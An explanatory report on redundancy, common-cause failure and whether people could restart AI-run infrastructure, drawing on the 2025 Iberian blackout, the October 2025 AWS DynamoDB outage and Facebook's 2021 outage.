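# Redundancy and single points of failure in AI-run infrastructure, and whether people could restart it

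## Redundancy, common causes of failure and recovery

Companies that run power grids, cloud services, transport and factories increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to operate, monitor and repair them. If that AI stopped working, or lost something it needs, such as electricity or a network connection, could people take over the service and restart it? Engineers faced the same question with ordinary automation long before AI, and much of the evidence comes from power cuts, pandemic planning and a weapons programme in which AI played no part. The answer depends partly on equipment, since a backup is useless if the event that disables the main system disables it too. It also depends on staff, who have to find the fault and remember how to run the service themselves.

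Robert Lee heads Dragos, a firm that sells security monitoring for industrial systems. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) asked companies what they would do if an AI application vanished overnight, for instance after a crash in the AI market, and whether they could work by hand or with older systems. He added that too many industrial companies already cannot establish what happened after an incident, and that AI will make this harder. His question is fair, although he has a commercial interest in the remedy he proposes, which is more monitoring.

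### Backups and what they share

Redundancy means having more than one component that can do a job, so the job continues when one fails. A hospital with a mains supply and a diesel generator has redundant power. A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops the whole system. If the mains and the generator both supply the wards through one switchboard, that switchboard is a single point of failure, and adding more generators would not change that.

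Redundancy reduces downtime because, if units fail independently, the chance that all of them are out at once is the product of their individual chances. For example, a pump that is out of action 1% of the time is down for about 88 hours a year. With a second such pump that can do the whole job alone, both are out together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, which is 0.01%, or 53 minutes a year.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. One flood can drown both pumps. One bad batch of bearings can wear out in both, and one technician can reassemble both wrongly on the same afternoon. Engineers call this common-cause failure: the failure of several supposedly separate components for one shared reason. The simplest way to put a number on it is the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers developed in the 1970s for nuclear plants. The model divides each unit's failures into two groups.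 A fraction β (beta) hits every unit at once, and the remainder hits each unit separately. If each unit is out of action for a share p of the time, then two units are out together for a share of roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose a tenth of the pumps' failures have a shared cause. Shared failures then take out both pumps 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time, and independent failures overlap 0.009² = 0.000081 of the time. Both pumps are therefore out 0.108% of the time, or about nine and a half hours a year, which is nearly eleven times the figure for fully independent pumps. Adding a third pump reduces only the independent part, to 0.009³, and the total drops to about 0.100%.

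| Pumps installed | All out together, if independent | All out together, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

If pumps fail independently, the third pump makes a total loss a hundred times rarer, but when some failures have shared causes, it prevents about 42 minutes of total outage a year. Adding more identical pumps cannot reduce the probability of a total loss below βp, the probability that a shared cause disables them all.

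Lowering the floor requires diversity, which means building backups differently so that one fault is less likely to hit them all. An electric pump and a diesel pump from different makers, in different rooms, have fewer ways to fail together. If diversity halved β to a twentieth, two pumps would be out together 0.059% of the time, which is better than any number of pumps with the original β. Diversity costs money, because the owner needs two sets of spare parts and staff who know two machines. It also protects only against the shared causes that somebody thought of. Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, and for AI systems that record is short. Two AI models may make the same mistakes even if they come from different companies.

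### How long a repair takes

Redundancy concerns how often a service stops. Users also care how long it stays stopped, and the usual measure of both together is availability, the share of time in which a system works:

availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time)

Repair time here runs from the failure to the restart, so it includes noticing the problem, finding the fault, getting parts and bringing the system back up. If a machine fails once in every 1,000 working hours and each repair takes one hour, its availability is 1,000 ÷ 1,001, or 99.9%. If each repair takes 100 hours, availability drops to 1,000 ÷ 1,100, or 90.9%, even though the machine is just as reliable. To get back to 99.9% with 100-hour repairs, it would have to run for about 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years, between failures.

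Losing the ability to repair a machine matters even if the machine seldom breaks. An AI tool that diagnoses faults may well cut repairs from 100 hours to one, and the availability figures will look excellent for years. Meanwhile, the engineers who used to diagnose the faults get less practice. When a failure disables both the machine and the AI tool, the repair time depends on how quickly those engineers can still do the work, which the earlier figures don't measure.

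Slow repair also undermines redundancy. If each of two independent pumps fails once per 1,000 working hours and takes ten hours to repair, each is out of service about 1% of the time, and both are out together about 0.01% of the time. If repairs take 100 hours, each pump is out 9.1% of the time and both are out together 0.83% of the time, more than eighty times as much. If nobody on the site can repair a pump any more, both pumps share that weakness.

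### Whether accidents in complex systems are inevitable

The arithmetic assumes that engineers can list the ways components affect one another. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems they cannot. He had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control panel light went out when the system sent a signal to close a relief valve. Operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but it had stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

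Perrow named two properties that make such accidents likely. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned or can readily see. It has tight coupling when each step follows quickly from the one before, leaving little time to stop and think. Perrow argued that a system with both properties is bound to have some serious accidents, which he called "normal" because they are inevitable, even if they are rare. He did not think redundancy would solve the problem, because extra safety devices add parts and connections and can hide one fault until a second occurs. He also thought managers faced a dilemma, because tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise.

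Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with studies of what they called high-reliability organisations. Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and one nuclear power station had the properties Perrow feared but very few serious accidents. The Berkeley group credited constant training, close attention to small errors, colleagues who checked each other's work, and the practice of letting whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. This last practice was their answer to Perrow's dilemma. The political scientist Scott Sagan then tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and found a series of near-disasters behind an apparently clean record. His finding counts against the more optimistic Berkeley view, since a few decades without a catastrophe are weak evidence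 about events that might come once a century. But Perrow's theory is also weak, because it gives no accident rate and so cannot be refuted by a long run without accidents.

The Berkeley reply is harder to apply to AI-run services, because the reliability it describes came from people who handled the system every day, and automation takes much of that handling away. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) apply Perrow's argument to AI in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. They argue that AI in infrastructure often works inside tightly coupled networks, where a small internal fault can spread far from its origin, and that it performs worst in situations unlike its training data. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not count incidents.

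### What AI runs at the end of 2026

How much any of this matters depends on what the AI is allowed to do. With advice, the AI recommends and a person decides. With supervised control, the AI acts while a person watches and can stop it. With unsupervised control, the AI acts and nobody routinely watches. Sharma and Pursiainen call these human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop. They add "human-in-command" for crises, when people set the goals and limits for any AI.

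Protective relays have long disconnected faulty power lines in a fraction of a second, with no human involved. A relay follows a rule that an engineer wrote down and other engineers can read, but an AI system learns its rule from data, and people may find that rule much harder to reconstruct.

In grid control rooms, AI mostly gives advice. Infrastructure operators had used it to make predictions and spot anomalies for years before chatbots arrived, according to a workshop report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Newer tools are more directly involved in operators' decisions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the company that runs most of the Texas grid, describes how machine learning could give operators recommendations in real time. EPRI (2026), the research institute of the American power industry, has shown an early-stage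 assistant that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms and has begun to suggest basic actions. A utility can run it on a laptop with no internet connection, which removes one cause of failure the assistant and the grid might otherwise share.

The best-documented grid deployment is at the California ISO, which runs most of California's grid and oversees reliability across much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generators out of service and about 200 for transmission equipment. Reviewing them takes analysts around 40 hours. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a team of AI agents (models that take actions with tools over many steps) now analyses the next day's 500-odd requests in under eight minutes each night and flags anomalies before the reviewers start work. The reviewers see the evidence behind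 each recommendation and make the final decision. This is a vendor's account, since Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which built the system.

At the conference panel that Khuhro describes, someone asked how to catch critical events that a model misses. Part of the answer was that human reviewers provide a second line of defence. They do so only if they also read the requests that the agents did not flag. If they stop reading those because the eight-minute report looks good enough, any request that the agents miss will get past the reviewers too.

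Direct control of a grid by AI is much rarer. *Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, finds that adoption is accelerating in forecasting and planning but is still limited in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. Regulators are only beginning to collect an inventory of the AI that utilities use. In September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission decided to make utilities report twice a year which AI they use and what kind of model it is (The News International, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*, 2026). The uses known so far include inspections, outage management and customer service. The regulators believe that utilities' use of AI creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, 2026). Utilities may not know enough about their own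 tools either. One expert said that most of them could not reconstruct what an AI system had done or why (Wilden, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, 2026).

A well-documented example of supervised control is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. On one tower, operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa (2022), which supplied the plant's AI, wrote that existing control methods could not do this job, which had depended on the judgement of plant staff.

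*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global, describes how the AI took over. Engineers first built a simulator from plant data and used it to train the AI by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score. For six months the AI only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted by hand. In January and February 2022 it ran the tower directly for 35 days without operators taking over. The plant formally adopted the AI in March 2023 after testing it for almost a year, and Yokogawa (2023) presented the adoption as a world first. The AI has now run the tower for more than four years. In its first year it cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control.

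ENEOS kept several protections around the AI. Fixed rules limit what it can do, the plant's older alarms and automatic shutdowns remain active, and operators can switch it off. These are diverse backups because none of them depends on the AI. But when the AI is off, a person has to control the two valves. An operator who joined after 2022 may never have done so for a whole shift, and Control Global mentions no practice runs. Running the tower smoothly without the AI might therefore depend on operators remembering how to work the valves, but keeping it safe does not.

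Cloud computing has gone further towards letting AI act alone. Microsoft sells an agent for its Azure cloud that investigates faults and can repair them. In March 2026 Microsoft reported that more than 1,300 of these agents were working on its own services and had mitigated over 35,000 incidents. By August, Microsoft (2026) was reporting that the agents were in use on more than 3,000 internal services and had "processed" 1.5 million incidents, which may mean anything from summarising an incident to fixing it. Customers can choose settings that range from recommendations reviewed by a person to fully automated responses. The incident totals do not separate cases where a person reviewed the agent's recommendation from cases where the agent acted alone.

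The competing agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, checks that each action is safe before taking it and confirms afterwards that the problem has gone. These checks should catch many slips but are less likely to catch a misdiagnosis, because the agent may rely on the same wrong diagnosis when it judges whether its repair worked.

Robotaxis are the most visible case of AI operating on the roads without constant supervision. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff respond when a car sends a request for help, but they do not watch every journey or steer the cars.

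## The Iberian blackout of April 2025 and restarting a dead power grid

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. Investigators did not name AI among the causes. But engineers in both countries had to restart a system from nothing with some of their usual tools out of action, and the staff of a failed AI-run service might have to do the same.

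An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. In its briefing on the final report, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel called the blackout Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage. All times below are Spanish time, an hour ahead of Portugal's.

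### How rising voltage shut the grid down

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a network. Too much damages equipment, so power plants have relays that disconnect them above a set level. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) lines between 380 and 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, while its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left almost no gap between the highest permitted voltage and the level at which plants could disconnect.

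Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power and push the voltage up. Shunt reactors, large coils that operators can connect to the grid, absorb it and bring the voltage down. Power plants can supply or absorb it. Spain's large conventional plants had to adjust how much they absorbed according to the voltage, but its wind and solar plants absorbed a fixed proportion of their output. When a solar plant cut its output, it therefore absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage even when the voltage was already too high.

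In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the Iberian grid swung in two episodes. According to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the account by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, its control room followed the agreed procedure by connecting more lines and reducing exports. Because the swings had pulled the voltage down, operators also disconnected some shunt reactors. These steps calmed the swings but tended to raise the voltage. Operators began reconnecting reactors at 12:22 and asked a gas plant in Andalusia to start up to help control the voltage. The plant needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed before it was ready.

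Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence of events from the final report. From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed as large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). At 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada that was delivering 355 MW. The plants behind it had also been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, and Red Eléctrica recorded the nearby voltage rising from just under 418 kV to 424 kV. Nineteen seconds later 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, and within two more seconds another 928 MW disconnected across several provinces. Each disconnection removed some absorption and left the long lines from the south more lightly loaded, so they supplied more reactive power. As a result, each relay that disconnected a plant to protect it raised the voltage at the next plant.

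The loss of generation also lowered the frequency, the number of cycles per second of alternating current, which stays at 50 hertz (Hz) while supply and demand balance. Automatic defences disconnected pumps at hydroelectric stations and then customers. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, and the panel found that the defences worked as designed. But disconnecting demand also raises voltage, which in this case made the problem worse. At 12:33:21 relays cut the alternating-current lines to France, and three seconds later the Iberian system collapsed.

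Grid operators plan for the loss of any single large component, a standard known as N-1. The Iberian grid had passed that check on the morning of the blackout, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. N-1 offers little protection against common-cause failures, such as high voltage disconnecting hundreds of generators. Spain had plenty of spare generation, but those plants also had relays that disconnect them when voltage gets too high.

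The parties disagree about blame. Red Eléctrica wrote that conventional plants had absorbed too little reactive power and that several generators had disconnected when they should not have. A ministerial committee accepted in the Spanish government's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A* that both may have happened, but it also found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled fewer voltage-controlling plants than in previous weeks. One such plant had dropped out the evening before the blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but then decided that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause for the blackout.

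Some of the sequence will probably remain unknown. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why certain generators disconnected, because their owners had no fault recordings. Lee's complaint that industrial companies cannot reconstruct their own incidents applies here to ordinary equipment.

### How a black start works

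Most power stations need electricity before they can produce any. They use it for pumps, fans and control systems, and to magnetise the generator. Normally they take it from the grid, but a dead grid can't supply it until some stations are running again. A black start solves this problem by restarting the grid without drawing power from outside it.

Restarting a dead grid begins at a power station that can start without outside electricity. Hydroelectric stations are well suited to this because a battery or small diesel generator can open the water gates, and the falling water then drives the turbines. Some gas turbines can also start without outside electricity. Operators then connect a line from that station to a second one, which uses the power to run its pumps and fans. An energised line with little load raises the voltage, so operators prefer short routes and use reactors, or some early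 load, to hold it down.

Next they reconnect customers in blocks, such as one district at a time. Each block slows the generators until their controls open the throttle or the water gates further. A common setting lets a generator's speed settle 4% lower at full load than at no load, which on a 50 Hz grid is 2 Hz. The settled drop in frequency after adding a block is then roughly

2 Hz × size of block ÷ capacity of the running generators

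If a single 100 MW generator feeds an isolated area, or island, reconnecting a 10 MW block of demand lowers the frequency by 0.2 Hz. A 50 MW block lowers it by 1 Hz, to 49 Hz, the level at which Spain's automatic defences start to disconnect customers. On a grid with 25,000 MW running, the same block would lower it by only 0.004 Hz. The frequency initially drops further than these figures before it settles, so operators leave a margin.

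Operators also have to guess how much power each block of customers will draw. After hours without power, fridges and air conditioners all start together and draw more than usual. Rooftop solar panels may reconnect a few minutes later and offset much of that demand. Operators bring the frequency back to 50 Hz before adding the next block. One power station usually takes the lead in holding the frequency, because two stations correcting the same error can work against each other.

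Once several islands are running, operators join them. The two sides must match in voltage and frequency, and their voltage waves must line up when the switch closes. If the islands differ by 0.1 Hz, the waves line up only briefly, once every ten seconds. A badly timed connection can damage generators and collapse both islands, so devices at the switch normally check the match and block an unsafe connection. Finally, operators connect the enlarged island to a neighbouring country's grid, which is large enough to steady the island's frequency.

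A country whose neighbour still has power can also restart its grid by importing electricity across the border and extending the live network inwards. This method doesn't require a power station that can start without outside electricity.

### How Spain and Portugal restored power

Spain used both methods. The links to France and Morocco had disconnected before the collapse could spread to those grids, and Red Eléctrica credits this with speeding up the recovery. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), European grid operators should help a blacked-out neighbour on request, unless doing so would endanger their own grid. The first line from France was live again eleven minutes after the blackout.

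Portugal's grid connects only to Spain's, so the collapse that shut it down also cut off outside help. Restarting it depended on two stations that could start without power from the grid, the Castelo de Bode hydroelectric station and the Tapada do Outeiro gas plant. Both failed to start at first, and the first successful start came more than three and a half hours after the blackout.

Most of the times below come from the chronology that ENTSO-E (2025) published eleven days after the blackout. The count of islands is from Power Peak Digest, and the last two entries are from the Spanish government's committee.

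| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal lose all power |
| 12:44 | First line from France is live |
| 13:04 | Link from Morocco is live |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydroelectric stations begin black starts |
| 13:35 | Eastern link from France is live |
| 15:30 | Eight black-start islands are running in Spain |
| 16:11 | First Portuguese station starts |
| 17:26 | Second Portuguese station starts, giving Portugal two islands |
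| 18:36 | First line from Spain to Portugal is live |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is fully restored |
| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is fully restored |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish supply is back |
| 14:36 | Red Eléctrica considers all Spanish supply restored |

In Spain, operators tried to use local power stations to build islands, small grids isolated from the rest of the network. This failed in Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, where they had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. The government's committee found that several plants required to start without outside power could not do so stably and joined only once voltage reached them from elsewhere. It also blamed renewable generation that operators could not control, which unbalanced the islands. The committee published little about individual plants because only one of the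 67 companies it consulted gave clear permission to release its data.

The failures delayed the recovery but did not stop it, because Spain could also draw power through separate links to France and Morocco. Portugal had no outside supply to fall back on until Spain recovered. *Power outage across the Iberian Peninsula affects Portugal* (2025), issued during the blackout by the Portuguese grid operator REN, describes supply returning very gradually, first around the two stations and then in adjacent areas.

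The next day, the Portuguese prime minister, Luís Montenegro, concluded that two such stations were not enough, according to ECO News' *Government targets two power plants for black start function*. Two more, Baixo Sabor and Alqueva, took on the role in January 2026. Pedro Amaral Jorge warned a Portuguese working group on the blackout that extra stations make a restart more complex, and that it can fail again halfway if the coordination is poor (Lusa, 2026). Coordination does get harder, since joining four islands takes at least three synchronisations, while joining two takes one. But operators need not use every station that can start, and a spare is most valuable when the first choice fails, as happened in Portugal.

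The panel recommended that black-start stations undergo realistic tests every three years, including tests of running an isolated part of the grid. Digital Substation reports that they should also be tested after any significant change to their voltage regulators or protection. According to Power Magazine, the tests should cover different operating modes and loads such as hydro pumps or batteries. Grid companies, distributors and generators should also rehearse a restart together at least every three years.

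European rules had already set the three-year interval for providers of black start. The more important change is the realism, because a station can start on its own and still be unable to hold an island when someone connects a town to it. Joint rehearsals matter for the same reason. Under the existing rules on *Compliance testing and periodic review of the restoration plan*, grid operators must check their restart plans by computer simulation at least every five years. A simulation can show that a route is too long or a block too large, but it can't test whether the diesel generator will start or whether somebody will answer the telephone.

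### Power, telecoms and computing

During a restart, people in different companies have to agree on each step. Grid operators tell a station how much to produce, distributors ask how much load they may add, and crews report what they find at substations. The panel found that voice communication failed at distributors and generators, although the transmission operators' own systems kept working. The Spanish committee also heard of communication problems between control centres and field crews, and in some cases between Red Eléctrica and distributors.

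Distributors normally switch their substations from a control centre. At several substations, remote control did not work even after the voltage had returned, so crews had to drive there and switch by hand, as Ukrainian crews had done in December 2015. The committee found that this slowed the restoration of power. Areas with scattered customers have more substations for the same demand, so crews have more places to visit.

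Power and telecoms form a second circular dependency. Telephone masts and exchanges run on batteries or generators when the mains fails, and many masts have only enough backup for a few hours. If they shut down before the power returns, grid engineers lose the network they need to restore it. As with a black start, grid companies need equipment that can run without the grid, in this case a communication system.

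The panel therefore recommended that grid operators and key generators have at least 24 hours of voice and data links that are independent of public telecoms networks. That is longer than the 12 hours Portugal took to restore its transmission grid and the nearly 16 Spain took, but shorter than the 72 hours that people in Portugal first expected, according to Portugal Resident's *Blackout "working group" hears how initial ideas*. The European rules on *Testing of communication systems* require companies to test the links every year but their backup power only every five years, even though the links work in a blackout only as long as the backup power does.

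ENTSO-E's *Policy 5* (2017) requires operators to have a backup for their control room that they can activate within three hours, and to test it at least once a year. If an AI system in a distant data centre ran the grid, it would also need backups for the data centre, the network to it and the measurements coming back from substations. Even if the data centre had diesel for days, it would be useless to a control room that could not reach it. A model on a local machine, like EPRI's alarm assistant, would not depend on the data centre or the network to it, but it would still receive no measurements from a substation whose data link was dead.

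### Which steps depended on operators

Machines already do the fastest parts of a restart. Generator controls respond to a new load within seconds, and devices at a switch can prevent an unsafe connection. People choose the route, decide how much load to add, and judge whether an island, a section of the grid running on its own, is steady enough to build on. In Galicia, people also had to decide to stop trying to build an island and wait for power from a neighbouring area. Good measurements help with such decisions, but the panel found that operators had too little information about the small generators connected to local networks.

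If AI normally ran dispatch, meaning which plants run and how much each produces, operators would lose some of these skills faster than others. Skill at choosing load blocks would probably be among the fastest to fade. Operators who dispatch plants every day learn which ones respond slowly and how much power a city uses on a sunny afternoon, and they need that knowledge when the forecasting tools are down. Controlling the voltage while energising lines also depends on daily experience. The ability to start the first station is less at risk because it depends on the station's own staff, maintenance and tests. Synchronisation is also less at risk, as long as the checking devices have power.

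The recovery also gives some grounds for optimism. Spain's government described the crisis as unprecedented in the country, so Red Eléctrica's operators had no earlier nationwide restart to learn from. They still restored the transmission grid in under 16 hours, with written plans, training and help from France and Morocco. People can evidently carry out a procedure they have hardly ever used for real. But these operators ran the grid every day, so we can't tell from the blackout how well they would have done with the same plans after ten years of watching an AI run it.

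The AI could not easily take over the restart either, because a system trained on records of normal operation would have very few examples of dead grids to learn from. Engineers could train it on simulated restarts instead, as ENEOS did with its distillation tower. The simulator would have to include power stations that fail to start and solar panels whose output operators cannot see. Otherwise, the AI would learn to restart a grid that is simpler than the real one.

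### Whether more automation would have prevented the collapse

There is good evidence that automation could have prevented the blackout. At 12:32 operators had connected only about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors. The rest was available, but someone had to decide to connect each reactor and then do it manually. Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the final voltage rise and the first large disconnection, and the grid was dead 27 seconds after that. The panel's simulations showed that a larger margin of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, and it recommended controlling the reactors automatically. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* concludes more broadly that automation must replace manual interventions in the grid.

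That conclusion goes too far, because automation also helped cause the collapse. Some relays disconnected plants at voltages the rules required the plants to withstand, or did so instantly when a short delay would have let a spike pass. Operators had switched a direct-current link with France to a constant-power setting to calm the earlier swings, so it kept exporting 1,000 MW until almost the last moment while Spain was running out of power. These devices all followed their settings. The grid lacked a device that connected a reactor when the local voltage got too high, which requires no AI, only a simple rule that an engineer can read and test.

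Speed is a much weaker argument for automating the restart. During the collapse operators had seconds, but the restart took many hours, and they could pause between steps to check an island or call a power station. Automation could still save time on routine work. ERIGrid 2.0's *Test Specification 16.01*, from a European research project, describes a test of a controller that reconnects parts of a grid in a fixed order. It waits at each step until voltage and frequency are within limits, which would keep it from adding a block too early. But it would have no instructions for what to do if the first station on its list failed to start, as stations did in both countries, and operators would then have to take over a half-finished restart.

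## Network outages of 2025 and 2026: Amazon's cloud and US air traffic control

In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's AWS disrupted customers for more than 14 hours. In November 2026 a fault in the network behind US air traffic control stopped departures nationwide. Both networks had enough electricity and spare equipment, but both faults involved parts that engineers had installed as backups, and people had to intervene before service recovered.

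### How Amazon's cloud lost an address

AWS rents out computers, storage and software from groups of data centres that it calls regions. Each region has several separate sites, called availability zones, so that a fire or power cut at one should leave the others running. Northern Virginia is the most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025). Many customers there use DynamoDB, a database service, and so do many of AWS's own services.

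Programs reach DynamoDB by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates that name into the numeric addresses of machines that can handle the request. DynamoDB has a large and changing fleet of these machines, so AWS uses software to keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the two parts of this software. The Planner monitors the machines and regularly writes a new plan listing which machines to use and how much traffic each should get. The Enactor puts the plans into effect. Three copies of it work independently in three availability zones, so losing one zone would not stop the updates.

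On the night of 19 October, two of the Enactors interfered with each other:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began updating addresses one by one. It ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner wrote many newer plans, and the second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest to every address.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan there with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and by now that check was out of date.
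4. The second Enactor began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted the old plan that the first Enactor had just put into effect.

Deleting that plan removed every numeric address from the record. From 23:48 Pacific time, any program that looked up DynamoDB in Northern Virginia got an empty answer and could not open a new connection, although the database itself had not failed.

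Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition, because the result depends on which of two processes reaches a step first. It can sit in software for years without doing harm until the timing is wrong. The three Enactors were good protection against the loss of a site, but they all ran the same software, so they shared its defects. A single Enactor could not have had this accident, although it would have been a single point of failure. This illustrates Perrow's complaint that redundancy adds connections as well as spares. Extra copies increase the number of pairs that can interfere with each other, from three pairs among three copies to fifteen among six.

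Normally an Enactor would have corrected a bad record by applying the next plan. But the clean-up had deleted the plan that the system still treated as active, and the inconsistency stopped all three Enactors from applying any new plan. AWS had given the Enactor as few dependencies as possible so that it could help with recovery in any emergency. That did not help because the problem was an error in the Enactor's own records, not a missing dependency.

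AWS's engineers therefore had to correct the fault by hand. They traced it to DynamoDB's DNS records within 50 minutes. By 01:15 they had made temporary fixes that reconnected some internal services and repaired internal tools they needed for the rest of the work. They had restored all the DNS records by 02:25, and customers regained their connections over the next 15 minutes as old copies of the empty record expired.

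### Why the servers took longer to recover

AWS also rents out virtual servers through a service called EC2. A program called the DropletWorkflow Manager tracks the physical machines that run them. It holds a lease on each machine, a record that expires unless the program checks the machine every few minutes. The checks needed DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the DNS failure. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a machine without a lease.

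When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew leases across the whole region. There were so many leases that requests expired before the managers could finish them, and every expired request created another attempt, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

A simplified example shows why waiting would not have helped. Suppose a manager can handle 100 requests a minute, each request expires after ten minutes, and 5,000 machines apply for a lease at once. In the first ten minutes, 1,000 machines get one. The other 4,000 requests then expire, and those machines apply again. If an expired request takes as long to handle as a valid one, the manager spends the next 40 minutes on expired requests while the new ones expire in the queue behind them, so no more machines get a lease. If staff empty the queue and admit 1,000 requests at a time, the manager can finish in 50 minutes. Grid operators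 reconnect customers in blocks after a blackout for a similar reason.

AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this situation. Its engineers tried several measures, taking care not to make things worse. At 04:14 they began limiting incoming work and restarting selected managers, which emptied the queues. All the machines had leases again by 05:28.

New servers could then start, but many could not connect to anything because the program that sends out network settings had its own backlog. The table divides the time AWS took to get new servers working normally into four stages.

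| Stage | Pacific time | Length |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB's address record is empty or under repair | 23:48–02:25 | 2 h 37 min |
| Managers cannot renew the leases | 02:25–05:28 | 3 h 3 min |
| Network settings arrive late | 05:28–10:36 | 5 h 8 min |
| Staff check that the system is stable and lift the limits | 10:36–13:50 | 3 h 14 min |

The original fault accounts for less than a fifth of the total time. An AI tool that found it instantly would have saved at most 50 minutes in the first stage, plus any time saved later because the backlog was shorter.

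Some of the automation also made recovery harder. AWS uses load balancers to distribute traffic among servers, and it runs automatic health checks to test whether these machines work. The checks included new servers whose network settings had not yet arrived, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed, and load balancers kept dropping out of service and returning. This overloaded the checking system, which then triggered an automatic switch away from some availability zones and removed more working capacity. At 09:36 engineers turned off the automatic switching, and the healthy machines returned to service.

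After the outage, AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It did not explain how staff would keep hundreds of thousands of records current in the meantime, which a company would have to work out if it lost its automation unexpectedly. AWS also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once and to add tests of how the managers recover their leases. It had already tested its systems at large scale, but running at full load is a different task from recovering after a region-wide loss of leases.

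The outage set off a debate about whether customers should spread their services over several regions. Doing so would have helped many of them. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although they fell out of sync with the tables in Northern Virginia. But services in other regions could still depend on Northern Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some customers of Redshift, AWS's data analysis service, could not run queries in any region because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Two AI services that both relied on Northern Virginia in this way could fail together even if different companies had built their models.

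The page where customers ask AWS for help also had a backup. It switched to another region as planned, but a system that holds account details then returned invalid responses, which caused the page to lock out legitimate users. AWS had designed the page to bypass that system if requests to it failed, but not if it returned wrong information. Backups for an AI system could have the same weakness if they start only when the AI stops responding, since an AI that is wrong may still respond normally.

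### Facebook's outage and circular dependencies

Facebook's engineers had a harder job on 4 October 2021 because many of their repair tools depended on the network that had failed. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, explained the outage the next day in *More details about the October 4 outage*.

Facebook's data centres communicate over a private worldwide network, the backbone. During routine maintenance, staff issued a command to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it disconnected all of the data centres. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

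The disconnection triggered a second failure. Facebook had programmed its DNS servers to stop advertising their location to the internet if they could not reach the data centres. The rule made sense when one site had a bad connection, since other sites would take over. With the backbone gone, no site could reach the data centres, so all the servers stopped advertising at once. They still worked, but nobody outside could find them. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* said that to outsiders it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from all the data centres at once.

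Losing DNS also disabled many of the internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate. During the outage, an employee told NBC News that there was "No internal tooling" and that people were "just sort of standing around" (quoted in CircleID, 2021). Facebook's separate network for reaching its equipment in an emergency was also down, so the company had to send engineers to the data centres. Security measures slowed them down, because the buildings were hard to enter and the routers were hard to alter even with physical access. Facebook and its other services, including WhatsApp and Instagram, were offline for about six hours.

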